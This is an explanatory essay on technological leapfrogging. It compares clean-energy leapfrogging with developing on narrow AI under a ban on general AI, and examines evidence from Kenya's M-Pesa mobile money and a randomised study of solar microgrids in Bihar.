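# Leapfrogging to clean energy as a model for developing with narrow AI only

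## What leapfrogging means and how the comparison with AI works

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries used. For example, most people in sub-Saharan Africa got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Since the 1980s, some energy specialists have hoped that countries with few coal plants could likewise go more or less straight to cleaner sources of electricity. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to ban general AI, meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, because they think it could be catastrophically dangerous. A ban would still allow narrow AI, which is built for one task or field, such as reading chest X-rays or forecasting weather. One could then hope that poorer countries would be able to develop with narrow AI alone, much as countries with few coal plants might develop with solar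 power.

### Where the energy claim comes from

José Goldemberg, a Brazilian physicist who ran the state of São Paulo's energy company in the 1980s and later served as a federal minister, gave the energy claim its best-known statement in *Leapfrog energy technologies* (1998). He argued that about seventy percent of the world's people want growth and development above all, and that the environmental consequences could be disastrous if they come to consume as people in rich countries do. He proposed that their countries build modern, efficient technology into their economies early on, and so skip some of the steps that industrialised countries took. The idea already appears in *Energy for a Sustainable World*, a 1987 book he wrote with three colleagues, and *Technological Leapfrogging* (1992) contains most of the argument.

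Leapfrogging requires that an economy can grow without its energy use growing as fast. Goldemberg's evidence for this was energy intensity, the energy a country uses divided by its gross domestic product. His lecture in the Asahi Glass Foundation's *2008 Blue Planet Prize Commemorative Lectures* (2008) traces the ratio from the nineteenth century on. In Britain it rose steeply between 1850 and 1880, while the country was building railways and steel mills, and then fell. Germany and the United States industrialised later and needed less energy per unit of output, and France and Japan needed even less. On this reading, latecomers could start with better machinery than the British had.

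The curves are suggestive, but there are only five. In *Leapfrogging strategies for developing countries*, a book chapter from the 1990s, Goldemberg granted that geography, population and history also shape energy intensity. He also reported that energy intensity was rising in developing countries at the time, with China a notable exception, and blamed this partly on outdated technology that industrialised countries had foisted on them. He could therefore show that some late industrialisers had once managed with less energy, but not that the poor countries of his own day were doing the same.

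For years he returned to the example of village lighting. People in isolated villages light their homes with kerosene, batteries or candles. Ordinary incandescent bulbs would use so much power that the village would probably need a connection to the grid, the shared network that carries electricity from power stations to users. A compact fluorescent bulb gives the same light for a quarter of the electricity, and at that level a solar panel is cheaper than a grid connection, so the village doesn't need a power line.

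Goldemberg's claim is more modest than it may seem. His main national example was the Brazilian government's energy plan for 1990 to 2010, under which energy use would still more than double, from 183.6 million to 386.6 million tonnes of oil equivalent, with natural gas supplying a larger share. On past trends, the 2010 figure would have been about 473.6 million. Goldemberg describes the saving as 30 percent, which fits if it refers to the growth in energy use; the total is only about 18 percent lower. Under the plan, Brazil would industrialise using less energy than past trends implied, but it would still go through a fossil-fuel stage.

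### One word for several kinds of leap

The lamp example conflates two kinds of leapfrogging. A household that goes from kerosene to a fluorescent bulb skips a device, the incandescent bulb, and could do so on grid power as easily as on solar. The second kind is skipping infrastructure, as when a village never gets a power line because its solar panels suffice. This saves far more, and it is what people usually mean when they say that Africa leapfrogged the landline.

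Economists who study competition between firms use "leapfrogging" in yet another sense, to mean a newcomer overtaking the market leader through a radical innovation, and some apply it to whole countries. Japan after the nineteenth-century Meiji restoration is perhaps the nearest case in Goldemberg's writing. It chose selectively among foreign technologies and became a world power in thirty years. Overtaking richer producers takes much more than buying their products. A country can install imported solar panels on its roofs and avoid building a lot of grid infrastructure without getting any closer to making solar cells itself.

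Writing about AI often mixes these meanings. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) raises the possibility that the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer countries, can "leapfrog legacy systems". This is a hope about infrastructure. DT Next's *Two speed AI* notes that applying an existing model to a particular job is far cheaper than building a new one, and infers that a leap into the next stage of industrialisation is possible. This is a hope about catching up as a producer, and cheap deployment is weak evidence for it. Whether narrow AI could make up for a ban on general AI is mostly an infrastructure question, because it depends on whether people can get the diagnosis or the forecast without anyone having built the general system.

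### Why latecomers might go first, and why they often don't

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron formulated the general idea in 1952 as the "advantage of backwardness". Part of the advantage is having no existing investments to write off. In DW's *Can developing countries leapfrog fossil fuels* (2026), Philipp Trotter, who teaches sustainability management at the University of Wuppertal, calls Mozambique one of the most interesting cases because it has "no sunk costs yet". India, by contrast, gets more than 70 percent of its power from coal, which is the only economic activity in some districts. Mozambique has hydropower and a lot of untapped sun and wind, but it is also free to choose gas, with projects worth billions of dollars off its northern coast.

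Latecomers also pay less, because early buyers have paid for the learning that lowers costs. Rahul Tongia, of the New Delhi think tank CSEP, argues that rich countries should keep deploying new technologies and "pay the premium" for them, since that brings the cost down for everyone else. The International Renewable Energy Agency finds that more than 90 percent of new clean power projects now produce electricity at a lower cost than new fossil-fuel plants. Latecomers can also adopt technology that others have already tested. Goldemberg gives the example of the British company ICI, which developed a way of making methanol with about 15 percent less energy, established it at its own plant in Billingham, and then licensed it to firms in rich and poor countries.

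The poorest countries don't have the newest equipment, so this explanation is incomplete. Goldemberg himself cites a comparison of vehicles in six southeast Asian economies by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found the most efficient technology in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, the most economically advanced of the six, and the least advanced technology in the Philippines, the poorest. The richer economies replaced their cars more often. They also had better roads, unleaded petrol, trained mechanics, and officials who could enforce an emissions standard. Economists call these complementary inputs, meaning the other things a technology needs before it is useful. A consultants' report that Goldemberg quotes treats the introduction of machinery without the training, institutions and infrastructure needed to sustain it as one of the main constraints on technological development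 in poorer countries.

Sometimes the inputs for leapfrogging are available and it still doesn't happen. Manufacturers in São Paulo state were selling nearly 100,000 air conditioners a year that each drew about a kilowatt, while the same companies built half-kilowatt models for export to the United States. They already had nearly all the technology they needed, though the better compressors came from Japan. It took strong government pressure to get them to change what they sold at home.

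Money is the other obstacle, and possibly the biggest one for clean energy. Wind and solar farms are cheap to run but expensive to build, so they suit countries that can borrow. Kenya generates almost 90 percent of its electricity from renewables, much of it geothermal. According to DW, its government began investing heavily in the 1990s and early 2000s, and used public money and development-bank loans to cover the risky early stages before private investors came in. Mozambique and Senegal have heavy debts and lower credit scores, and might not get the same loans on terms they could afford.

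Watson and Sauter (2011), in *Sustainable innovation through leapfrogging*, reviewed the literature and four case studies and found that leapfrogging is possible, but that the factors that mattered for success were different in each case. This limits how far one can generalise, and countries that try it should expect some trial and error. Mousa (2026), in *AI won’t be the next leapfrog miracle*, doubts that AI will repeat the mobile phone's success, partly because several missing inputs tend to block a technology at the same time.

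### Thurber's three tests

In *Assessing Energy Technology Leapfrogs* (2024), Mark Thurber, an energy researcher at Stanford, tried to make the idea more usable. He took the spread of mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s as his model of success and drew three conditions from it: richer countries had already proved the technology, it let poorer countries avoid building costly infrastructure, and it worked at least as well for users as what it replaced. He then scored several energy technologies on these conditions, comparing each with a particular rival for a particular use.

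| New technology | What it would replace | Proven in richer countries | Avoids costly infrastructure | Works as well for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Landlines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid-scale wind and solar | Fossil-fuel plants, for cheap bulk power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed solar | Grid power for homes and businesses | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Solar mini-grids | Grid power for all uses | No | Yes | Yes |
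| Batteries | Fossil-fuel plants that balance supply and demand | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Green hydrogen | Fossil-fuel plants that balance supply and demand | No | No | Unknown |

Wind and solar farms get full marks for supplying cheap electricity in bulk. Thurber's example is Kenya, where they make up more than 20 percent of generating capacity, well above the share in rich countries at a comparable stage. But they can't supply electricity on demand, so something else has to match supply to demand from hour to hour. Rich countries have mostly used gas plants for that. California now uses batteries to shift a lot of solar power into the evening, but it also has plenty of conventional plants as backup, which a country that skipped them would lack.

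Distributed solar means small systems that households, farms and firms own themselves, on or off the grid. It loses half a mark on the user's side because, even with a battery, people can't draw as much power as they want whenever they want, as they can with a good grid connection or a diesel generator. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, could in principle store energy for months, but nobody has yet shown that it pays. Hydrogen also makes pipeline steel brittle, so a country that chose it would probably need more expensive new infrastructure than before. Thurber worries that talk of a hydrogen leapfrog distracts governments from things that already work.

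The tests come from a single success, and Watson and Sauter's review gives reason to be wary of that. The scores also go out of date. In Research Outreach's *Technological leapfrogging the global energy crisis* (2018), Goldemberg listed large-scale battery storage among the technologies that had failed, but six years later Thurber gave it partial credit. Even in the model case, the new network was useful partly because an old one existed, since most of the early calls from African mobile phones went to landlines.

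### The comparison with AI, term by term

No published work seems to make the whole comparison between clean energy and narrow AI for poorer countries, so the version below is assembled from parts. The closest is a blog post, *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025), which doesn't mention poorer countries.

Fossil fuels correspond to general AI. Both are useful for nearly everything, and critics of both object to the harms that come with that usefulness. The comparison is weakest on timing. The AI that worries people most is superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. Rich countries went through their coal stage long ago, but leapfrogging superintelligence would mean skipping a stage that no country has reached yet.

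Solar power corresponds to narrow AI. Wood's candidates for the clean alternative are "Scientist AI" and "Tool AI", proposals for systems that lack a will of their own and that people can inspect and control. Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. Keep The Future Human, in which Anthony Aguirre sets out the idea, includes in it both AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, and a small language model, which is general but not very capable. The difference matters because much current AI consists of general-purpose models, such as large language models, which handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. These models don't fit clearly on either side of the analogy, and proposed bans differ on which systems they would prohibit.

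Carbon damage corresponds to the danger that a ban is meant to prevent. The usual argument, as in *We don’t need AGI for an amazing future*, is that a general AI could improve itself until it became superintelligent, and that people might then be unable to control it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced the best-known appeal, an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The fears in its preamble range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), 64 percent of Americans think developers should hold off until they can show that superintelligence is safe and controllable. Carbon damage is already happening and scientists can measure it, so it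 is much better understood than the AI danger, which is a forecast on which experts disagree.

Wood argues that people resisted giving up dirty energy while clean energy cost more, but no longer needed persuading once it became cheaper. Developers would likewise leave general AI alone if safer systems could deliver the benefits they expect from it. Cost figures now support this reasoning for energy, but for AI it is so far mostly a hope, and Wood admits that the analogy oversimplifies. Under a ban, developers would have to stop even if narrow AI were not the better option, so poorer countries would need to know how much they stood to lose.

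Poorer countries also have a different role in the two cases. A poor country that burns coal adds to the carbon in the air, and those asking it to stop have burned coal themselves. Few poorer countries are likely to build general AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues point out in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that companies are building it mainly in rich countries, while its effects are likely to fall disproportionately on poorer ones with weak state institutions. A ban would mainly restrict those building it, while poorer countries would give up using a technology made elsewhere and avoid some of its risk.

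Thurber's tests can be applied to AI with little change. The questions are whether a narrow system has already worked somewhere, whether it lets a country do without expensive things it lacks, such as data centres or specialists, and whether it serves the user as well as a general system would. The last test looks like the hardest to pass, for much the same reason that home solar only partly passes it. A clinic can't ask its chest X-ray software about a rash, just as a household with a panel and a battery has to think about what it switches on.

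## Mobile phones and mobile money in Kenya

Mobile phones are the usual example of successful leapfrogging, and Thurber took his three tests from them. In Kenya, phones also made a further leap to mobile money possible. Most Kenyans had no bank account when they began to pay each other by phone, and economists have studied this change closely.

### Phones spread faster than banks

Mobile phone penetration in Africa rose from 3 percent in 2002 to 48 percent in 2010 (Mas and Radcliffe, *Mobile Payments go Viral*, 2010). By 2015, sub-Saharan Africa had 747.4 million mobile subscribers (Suri, 2017). A mobile operator can serve everyone within range of a mast without running a wire to each customer, as a landline company must. Operators also sold airtime in advance and in very small amounts. Mas and Radcliffe think phones reached poor people so quickly because this let operators profit on every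 card they sold, whoever bought it.

Banks make most of their money by collecting deposits and reinvesting them, so a branch isn't worth opening for customers with only a few dollars. In 2006, only 19 percent of Kenyans had a bank account and there were about 1.5 branches for every 100,000 people, according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010). Phone penetration was already nearly 30 percent. Two years later, 21 percent had bank accounts and phone penetration had reached 55 percent, according to *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya* (Nyaoma, 2010), a workshop presentation by the central bank's director of banking services.

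### How M-Pesa works

Vodafone, the British phone company, developed M-Pesa with a British aid grant to let people receive and repay small loans by phone. The pilot was hard to connect to the lenders' systems, and customers mostly wanted to send each other money. Safaricom, Vodafone's Kenyan affiliate, therefore launched it in March 2007 as a way to send money home. About 17 percent of Kenyan households depended on such transfers as their main income. Most people had been sending cash with bus and shared-taxi companies, which had no licence to carry it and sometimes lost it, or through the post office, which was slow and expensive.

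Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send $20 to her mother in a village.

1. She registers at a shop that acts as an M-Pesa agent. Safaricom opens an account for her phone number, which she reaches through a menu on her SIM card.
2. She gives the agent $20 in cash. The agent has already paid for a stock of electronic money, called float, and passes $20 of it to her account.
3. She enters her mother's number, the amount and a PIN. Her phone sends the instruction as a secure text message, and Safaricom moves the balance.
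4. Her mother goes to an agent near the village, sends the electronic money to the agent's account and takes cash.

In 2010 the deposit was free, the transfer cost about 40 cents and the withdrawal about 33 cents, so sending $20 cost 3 to 4 percent of the amount. Safaricom pays the agents a fee for each exchange. This transfer leaves the Nairobi agent with more cash and less float, and the village agent with the opposite. Someone must still carry banknotes to the village, usually from a bank branch, and customers often complained that agents had run out of cash.

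Safaricom keeps all M-Pesa customer balances in pooled accounts at regulated banks. It is not allowed to lend the money, and the interest goes to a charitable trust. By January 2010 M-Pesa had 9 million customers and 16,900 outlets, while Kenya had only 840 bank branches.

### What the central bank did and didn't do

The Central Bank of Kenya reviewed M-Pesa before it started. *The Need for a Leapfrog Strategy*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the bank with a deliberately hands-off approach, which is right about licensing. Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. In January 2007 the bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa wasn't banking, because customers stayed in control of their money, nobody lent it on, and it earned them no interest. The central bank had no clear authority over payment firms that weren't banks, and Parliament had not yet taken up a bill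 to provide it. In February the acting governor sent Safaricom a "letter of no objection", on condition that the company guarded against fraud and money laundering and kept proper records.

The technical checks, which came before formal rules, look weaker than one would like, even in the account the Alliance for Financial Inclusion wrote with the central bank. Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested the system, had also developed the software.

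The banks objected once M-Pesa had more customers than all of them combined. They complained that M-Pesa could use shops as agents while the rules barred banks from doing so. In December 2008 the finance minister called for an audit. The central bank carried it out and declared the service safe, and in 2010 Kenya allowed banks to use agents too. A more cautious regulator could probably have stopped M-Pesa in its first year without breaking any rule.

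### Why cash users jump and card users don't

The United States had payment cards long before Kenya had M-Pesa, but by 2017 Americans were far less likely than Kenyans to pay by phone. Han and Wang (2026) try to explain this in *Technology Adoption and Leapfrogging*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, using data on 94 countries. Card ownership rises steadily with national income. Use of mobile payment rises with income among the poorest countries, falls among middle-income countries, and rises again among rich ones.

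In their model, cash, cards and mobile payment arrive in that order. Each has a cost per dollar spent, which for cash includes handling and theft. Cards and mobile payment also have a one-off joining cost. People switch if they spend enough for the savings per dollar to cover the joining cost.

In an invented example, cash costs 3 cents per dollar spent, a card 2 cents, and mobile money 1.9 cents. Getting a card costs $300, joining mobile money costs $100, and everyone plans ten years ahead.

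Amina spends $1,500 a year. A card would save her $150 over ten years, which is less than it would cost her, so she doesn't get one. Mobile money would save her $165 over the same period, which is more than the $100 it costs to join, so she switches straight from cash to mobile money. Beth spends $5,000 a year. A card saves her $500 over ten years, so she got one as soon as she could. When mobile money arrives, it would save her only another $50, which is less than the cost of joining, so she stays with her card. If cards had never existed, mobile money would have saved her $550 and she would have joined at once.

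Han and Wang's numbers follow the same pattern. In their model, a person switches once yearly income times the saving per dollar exceeds 5 percent of the joining cost. With their estimates, this rule gives the following thresholds.

| Switch | Cost of joining | Saving per $100 spent | Worth it above a yearly income of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to card | $590 | 90 cents | about $3,300 |
| Cash to mobile money | $176 | 90.5 cents | about $970 |
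| Card to mobile money | $176 | half a cent | about $176,000 |
| Card to an add-on such as Apple Pay | $78 | half a cent | about $78,000 |

The half-cent saving shouldn't be taken literally. Han and Wang took the running costs of cash and cards from a European study, but they chose the mobile cost so that their model would reproduce how many people in each country had switched. The standard error of that mobile cost is about 14 cents per $100, many times the saving. They also fitted their curve without countries where fewer than 10 percent of adults used mobile payment, and they acknowledge that many things besides income affect adoption. The basic logic still seems worth checking against other cases. In South Africa, where many people had bank accounts, two large operators closed their mobile money services, as Suri and Jack note in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*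 (2016). The older alternative can also be something other than a card. Mobile payment was slow to catch on in the Philippines partly because pawnshops already sent money around the country for 3 percent.

Kenya's first M-Pesa users only partly fit the model, which predicts that better-off people switch first but also implies that people with bank accounts have little reason to switch. In a 2008 survey, 72 percent of M-Pesa users had a bank account, compared with 36 percent of non-users, and users spent 65 percent more. People with accounts probably joined because an account in Nairobi was little use for sending money to a village with no branch. So M-Pesa began as an addition to banking for people who had accounts, and became a substitute for banking as poorer people joined.

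The poorest gain least in the model, because many of them never spend enough to switch from cash. The benefit of introducing mobile payment, added up over future years, peaks at about $125 per person in countries with an average income of around $2,100, but is only $14 at an average income of $300. Rich countries also still have the cheaper payment system overall, even where fewer people pay by phone. Kenyans therefore don't necessarily pay less than Americans to make payments, even though Kenya overtook the United States in using mobile payment.

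### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Tavneet Suri of MIT and William Jack of Georgetown University produced the best-known evidence. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned to them over the next six years. They counted how many new agents opened within a kilometre of each home between 2008 and 2010, and compared households that had gained more agents with others in the same small district that had gained fewer. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because users were richer to begin with.

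This works only if agents didn't choose places where people were about to do well anyway. Suri and Jack found that neither household characteristics in 2008 nor food consumption in a separate 2007 survey predicted where agents would open. They ignored agents that opened after 2010, when growing competition may have made companies more selective about location.

By 2014, consumption per person was about 1.2 percent higher for each extra agent nearby, and about 3.1 percent higher in households headed by women. A woman-headed household that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more than one that had gained none, and was 9.2 percentage points less likely to be in extreme poverty, which the study defines as living on less than $1.25 a day. Suri and Jack applied their estimates to the average increase in agents and scaled the result up to the whole country to get their figure of 194,000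 households lifted out of poverty. They call this 2 percent of Kenyan households, but it is nearly 4 percent of the 5 million households they count.

The finding is much firmer for households headed by women. When Suri and Jack measured the change in consumption since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, they found a gain for these households but, if anything, a slight fall for those headed by men. They dropped Nairobi from the survey after 2011 and could not find 35 percent of the other households by 2014, which left 1,608. The results on consumption and poverty held up when they reweighted the data to allow for these losses, and when they used only villages where fewer households had gone missing.

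### The critics

In 2019, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere criticized almost every part of Suri and Jack's study in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* Some of their points on method are overstated. They object that the study has no control group, but households that gained few or no agents serve as one, although they were not randomly assigned. They also suspect that agents went where people had money. Suri and Jack's checks on where agents opened answer this reasonably well, though not conclusively.

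The objection about displacement is harder to answer. Suri and Jack estimate that M-Pesa led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. If a woman opens a stall and takes customers from her neighbour, some of her gain is the neighbour's loss. The study may also overstate the benefit, because the neighbour's household could be in the comparison group. Scaling the result up to the whole country would carry over any such error.

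Bateman and colleagues also cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 percent of micro, small and medium-sized firms closed within a year of opening. Consumption in 2014 already reflects any such failures, except among families who had left the household survey, so this objection matters less than it may seem. Debt is a more serious gap in the evidence, because M-Pesa makes it easy to borrow and to gamble, and a household that spends borrowed money looks better off until it has to repay. The critics also object that much of Safaricom's profit, about $620 million in 2019, goes to foreign shareholders. This is a fair complaint about who gains most, but it doesn't show that users lost.

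Suri and Jack don't seem to have replied in print. Answering earlier critics, Jack and Suri (2012) granted that phones were unlikely to be a panacea and that the poor had been slower to join M-Pesa, but found no sign in their data that it was hurting them.

A Gates Foundation research brief lists later experiments in Uganda, Bangladesh, Niger and Malawi. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) reviews the wider literature and highlights effects on resilience, migration to cities and food security. Suri is the review's senior editor and Jack a co-editor, so it isn't an independent assessment of their own study.

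### Better-off households and a more productive country

A household can be better off without the country producing any more. If a harvest fails, money from a brother in Nairobi can feed his sister's family, but it doesn't increase the amount of food grown. The best evidence for mobile money is on this kind of informal insurance. In their earlier work, Suri and Jack found that when something went wrong, people with access to M-Pesa received more money, faster and from more people. *Mobile money and the economy*, a review of the research, also finds the evidence on risk-sharing convincing. Bateman and colleagues point out that this insurance helps only people whose relatives have money to send, which is one reason not to expect it to end poverty.

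There is less evidence that M-Pesa made Kenya more productive. Women who moved from farming into trade may have produced more there, but they may also have displaced other traders, so it is hard to know how much of their income was new. Bateman and colleagues cite an estimate by Beck and others (2015) that M-Pesa added as much as half a percent a year to productivity by making it easier for firms to buy on credit. The estimate comes from an economic model, not from a comparison of firms with and without the service. CSIS quotes the late Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, who thought the mobile revolution had failed to create an infrastructural base for economic development. Kenyans became consumers of a very useful service, but this did not by itself lead to new factories.

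### Mobile money in 2025

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, counted 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025, of which 593 million were active in a given month (Storchi, 2026, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*). More than half of the registered accounts are in sub-Saharan Africa. Mobile money has sometimes been slow to succeed outside Kenya. *Designing Mobile Money Services* (Mas and Morawczynski, 2009) reported that M-Pesa in Tanzania had only just passed 100,000 customers after about a year, but Tanzania now has one of the world's highest rates of account ownership.

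About $2.1 trillion moved through mobile money in 2025. The total counts every deposit, transfer and withdrawal, so it doesn't measure wealth or output. If a worker deposits $20 and sends it to her mother, who withdraws it, the total rises by $60.

In 2024, half of Kenyan adults saved with mobile money and 32 percent borrowed through it, which makes the critics' worry about debt more pressing than it was when Suri and Jack finished their survey. Women are still less likely than men to have an account in most of the countries the GSMA surveyed, although in Kenya, households headed by women gained the most.

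### What Kenya skipped and what it still needed

Kenyans could phone each other without landlines and pay each other without cards or a nearby bank branch. They still needed masts, electricity to run them and a way to charge their phones. Mobile money also needed agents, of whom Kenya had 110,000 by 2014, and the agents needed cash from banks. Banks also held the customers' money, and a central bank had to make sure it was there. Links between banks and mobile money are growing. In 2025, people worldwide moved $167 billion from bank accounts into mobile money and deposited $430 billion in cash through agents.

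Mobile money also differs from the mobile phone in a way that matters for Thurber's tests, because rich countries had proved the phone before Africa adopted it, but none had shown that a payment system like M-Pesa would work on a national scale. Kenya took that risk at fairly low cost because the phones and the network were already there. Electricity is harder to skip in this way, since a factory needs far more of it than a phone does.

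## Off-grid solar in rural India and Africa

Off-grid solar means solar panels, with or without batteries, that serve a home or village with no connection to the grid. The smallest product is a lantern that also charges a phone. A solar home system runs a few appliances, and a microgrid shares a panel among several neighbours. In 2012 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, wrote that developing countries could leapfrog to cleaner energy as they had leapfrogged landlines. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, 30 to 60 percent of rural homes now have a panel. This seems to support his claim, though a family may buy a panel only because no power line has reached it. Finding out whether solar replaces the grid requires studying people who can choose between the two.

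### The Bihar experiment

Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues (2026) studied solar microgrids in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, in *The Global Electrification Frontier and Climate Change*. In 2012 only a quarter of Bihar's households had electricity, a lower share than in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers chose 100 villages that the government listed as unelectrified and worked with Husk Power Systems, which sold the microgrids. Each microgrid had a 240-watt panel for six to nine households. Each household got its own battery, 25 to 40 watts of power, two LED bulbs and a socket, which most people used to charge phones. This is close to Goldemberg's example of village lighting, with LEDs instead of fluorescent bulbs.

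The researchers randomly assigned the villages to three groups. In 33 villages Husk charged its normal price of 200 rupees a month, about $3.30, which it later cut to 160 rupees in 11 of them. In another 33 it charged 100 rupees, and in the remaining 34 it offered nothing. The experiment ran from January 2014 to mid-2016. The team surveyed about 3,000 households before it began, as it ended, and again in May 2017.

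By 2016, the half-price offer had raised the share of households connected to a microgrid by 19 percentage points, and the normal-price offer by 6 points. Husk then charged 170 rupees in all 66 villages. A year later, these gains had shrunk to 8 and 2 points. The price rise explains part of the fall in the half-price villages, but the price had gone down in most of the normal-price villages.

Meanwhile, the Indian government was quickly extending the grid, from 29 percent of the villages in 2013 to 72 percent in 2017. Many households hooked up informally, paying a middleman instead of the utility. Others bought evening power from a local entrepreneur with a diesel generator, or bought their own solar panel and battery.

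| Main source of electricity (% of households) | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal grid connection | 2 | 18 | 35 |
| Informal grid connection | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Diesel generator | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Own solar system | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Solar microgrid | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| None | 73 | 60 | 36 |

People were switching to the grid because it was cheap and could run a fan or a television, even though it was unreliable. Formal customers paid an average of 84 rupees a month and informal ones 32, while the electricity cost the utility about 233. Between five and ten in the evening, when people most wanted power, the grid supplied about two hours on average in 2013 and not quite three in 2017. On one day in four it supplied none, and every off-grid source did better in the evening.

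### Turning choices into rupees

Burgess and colleagues wanted to know what each source was worth to households, so they built a model of how people choose among the five sources and having no electricity. Each household picks the option with the highest score. A source scores higher if it supplies more power in the evening, and lower if it costs more. The score also depends on the household's size, wealth and schooling, on how good the source is in that village in ways the survey didn't measure, and on chance. Let V be a source's score before chance comes in, and let having no electricity score zero. Then:

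- chance of choosing source j = exp(Vⱼ) / (1 + sum of exp(V) over all sources on offer)
- household surplus in rupees = ln(1 + sum of exp(V) over all sources on offer) / a

Household surplus is what electricity is worth to a household beyond what the household pays for it. The number a is how much a one-rupee increase in price lowers a score, so dividing by a converts scores into money. Because of the logarithm, a new source adds less surplus if the household already has good ones.

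The experiment was needed to estimate a because a diesel operator may charge more in a village where he offers better service, which makes his customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The experimental estimate, 5.85 per 100 rupees, is nearly three times as large as one from the same surveys without the experiment, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.10. The rupee totals are therefore rough. The comparison between grid and solar is probably more reliable, since the same estimate converts both to rupees. The grid was not randomly assigned to villages, so the estimate of its value depends more on the model than the estimate for microgrids does.

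The model also gives price elasticities, the percentage change in customers when the price rises by one percent. For the off-grid sources these were around −2, ranging from −1.90 for diesel to −2.55 for a household's own solar system. Suppose 100 households each pay 100 rupees a month for a service with an elasticity of −2. If the price rises to 110 rupees, about 20 households give it up, and the seller's income falls from 10,000 rupees to 8,800. Those 20 thought the service was worth at least 100 rupees but less than 110, so each had been getting a surplus of under 10 rupees.

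For formal grid connections, the elasticity was −0.70. The same price rise would drive away only about seven customers in 100 and raise income to 10,230 rupees. Customers would stay partly because the grid is subsidized. If it charged enough to cover the cost of its electricity, the elasticity would be −1.33.

### What households gained and who paid for it

Burgess and colleagues used the model to simulate improving one technology at a time, starting from the villages' conditions in 2013. The amounts below are in rupees per household per year, averaged over all households, including those without electricity. The model's shares differ slightly from those in the survey.

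| Scenario | Households with electricity | Household surplus | Utility's loss | Carbon damage | Net result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 as it was | 31% | 269 | 148 | 588 | −466 |
| 2013 with the solar of 2017 | 50% | 407 | 138 | 502 | −232 |
| 2013 with the grid of 2017 | 52% | 988 | 793 | 1,170 | −975 |
| 2013 with the grid of 2017, sold at cost | 36% | 509 | 0 | 740 | −234 |
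| 2017 as it was | 65% | 1,169 | 857 | 1,094 | −781 |

Better solar and a better grid would have brought electricity to about the same number of homes. But better solar adds 138 rupees of household surplus, while a better grid adds 719, or 5.2 times as much. This is the study's best-known result. It compares how much each technology improved between 2013 and 2017, not a grid connection with a solar panel. In those years the grid reached many new villages, while the price of a home solar system fell by only about 10 percent.

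The exact ratio also depends on modelling choices. An abstract on Greenstone's website gives 6.6 instead of 5.2, which is about what the paper's appendix implies if formal and informal connections count as a single source. Subsidies and theft affect the ratio more. If every grid customer paid the cost of the electricity, the improved grid would be worth 310 rupees more to households than having no grid, while improved solar is worth 168 rupees more than having no solar, so the grid's lead would shrink to a little under two to one. This comparison still leaves out the cost of poles and wires, and India's programme to reach its last 18,452 unelectrified villages had an estimated cost of $11 billion.

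Over the whole period, households gained 900 rupees a year in surplus. The utility lost about 700 rupees more than before, because it sold power below cost and got nothing from informal customers. Bihar as a whole therefore gained only about a fifth as much as the households did. Carbon damage also rose by about 500 rupees because India's grid runs mostly on coal, so the world was left 315 rupees worse off.

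The loss to the world is one of the less certain findings. When Burgess and colleagues counted formal and informal connections as one source, the same years of electrification produced a gain of 194 rupees. On the other hand, they assumed that every household with electricity used 720 kilowatt-hours a year, whatever its source. That must be far too much for a diesel customer with a couple of bulbs, so they probably overstated the emissions that villages saved by giving up diesel. The villages' emissions are tiny in any case. Electricity use causes about 100 times as much carbon dioxide per person in the United States, so it is hard to argue that the villagers should be the ones to go without a grid.

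Charging more for grid power would not easily fix the utility's losses. In a simulation where the grid has reached every village and incomes have risen, 74 percent of households have a formal connection and 24 percent an informal one. If the utility then raises the formal price to cover its costs, formal connections fall to 15 percent and informal ones rise to 83 percent. Just as many homes have electricity, but the utility loses more money.

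### A stop-gap technology

Burgess and colleagues call off-grid solar a stop-gap, a technology that people use until a better one arrives. One test of whether a technology is a stop-gap or a leap is what its users do once the older technology becomes available. People with mobile phones, for example, have little reason to get a landline when the phone company starts offering one. In Bihar, improving solar was worth 138 rupees to households if the grid stayed as it was in 2013, but only 86 rupees if the grid improved too. Households with solid roofs, a common sign of wealth, were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose the grid. When the researchers simulated a village with a reliable grid and nobody below the median income, almost everyone used the grid.

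The researchers therefore describe off-grid solar as a bridge to the grid. Greenstone said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that "people don't like the solar panels very much," according to an article by Jeff McMahon. That claim is stronger than his own study supports, since the study estimated that better solar alone would have raised the share of homes with electricity from 31 to 50 percent. Of the 258 surveyed households with a microgrid in 2016, only a quarter had moved to the grid a year later. Another quarter had no electricity, and about a fifth had bought their own panels.

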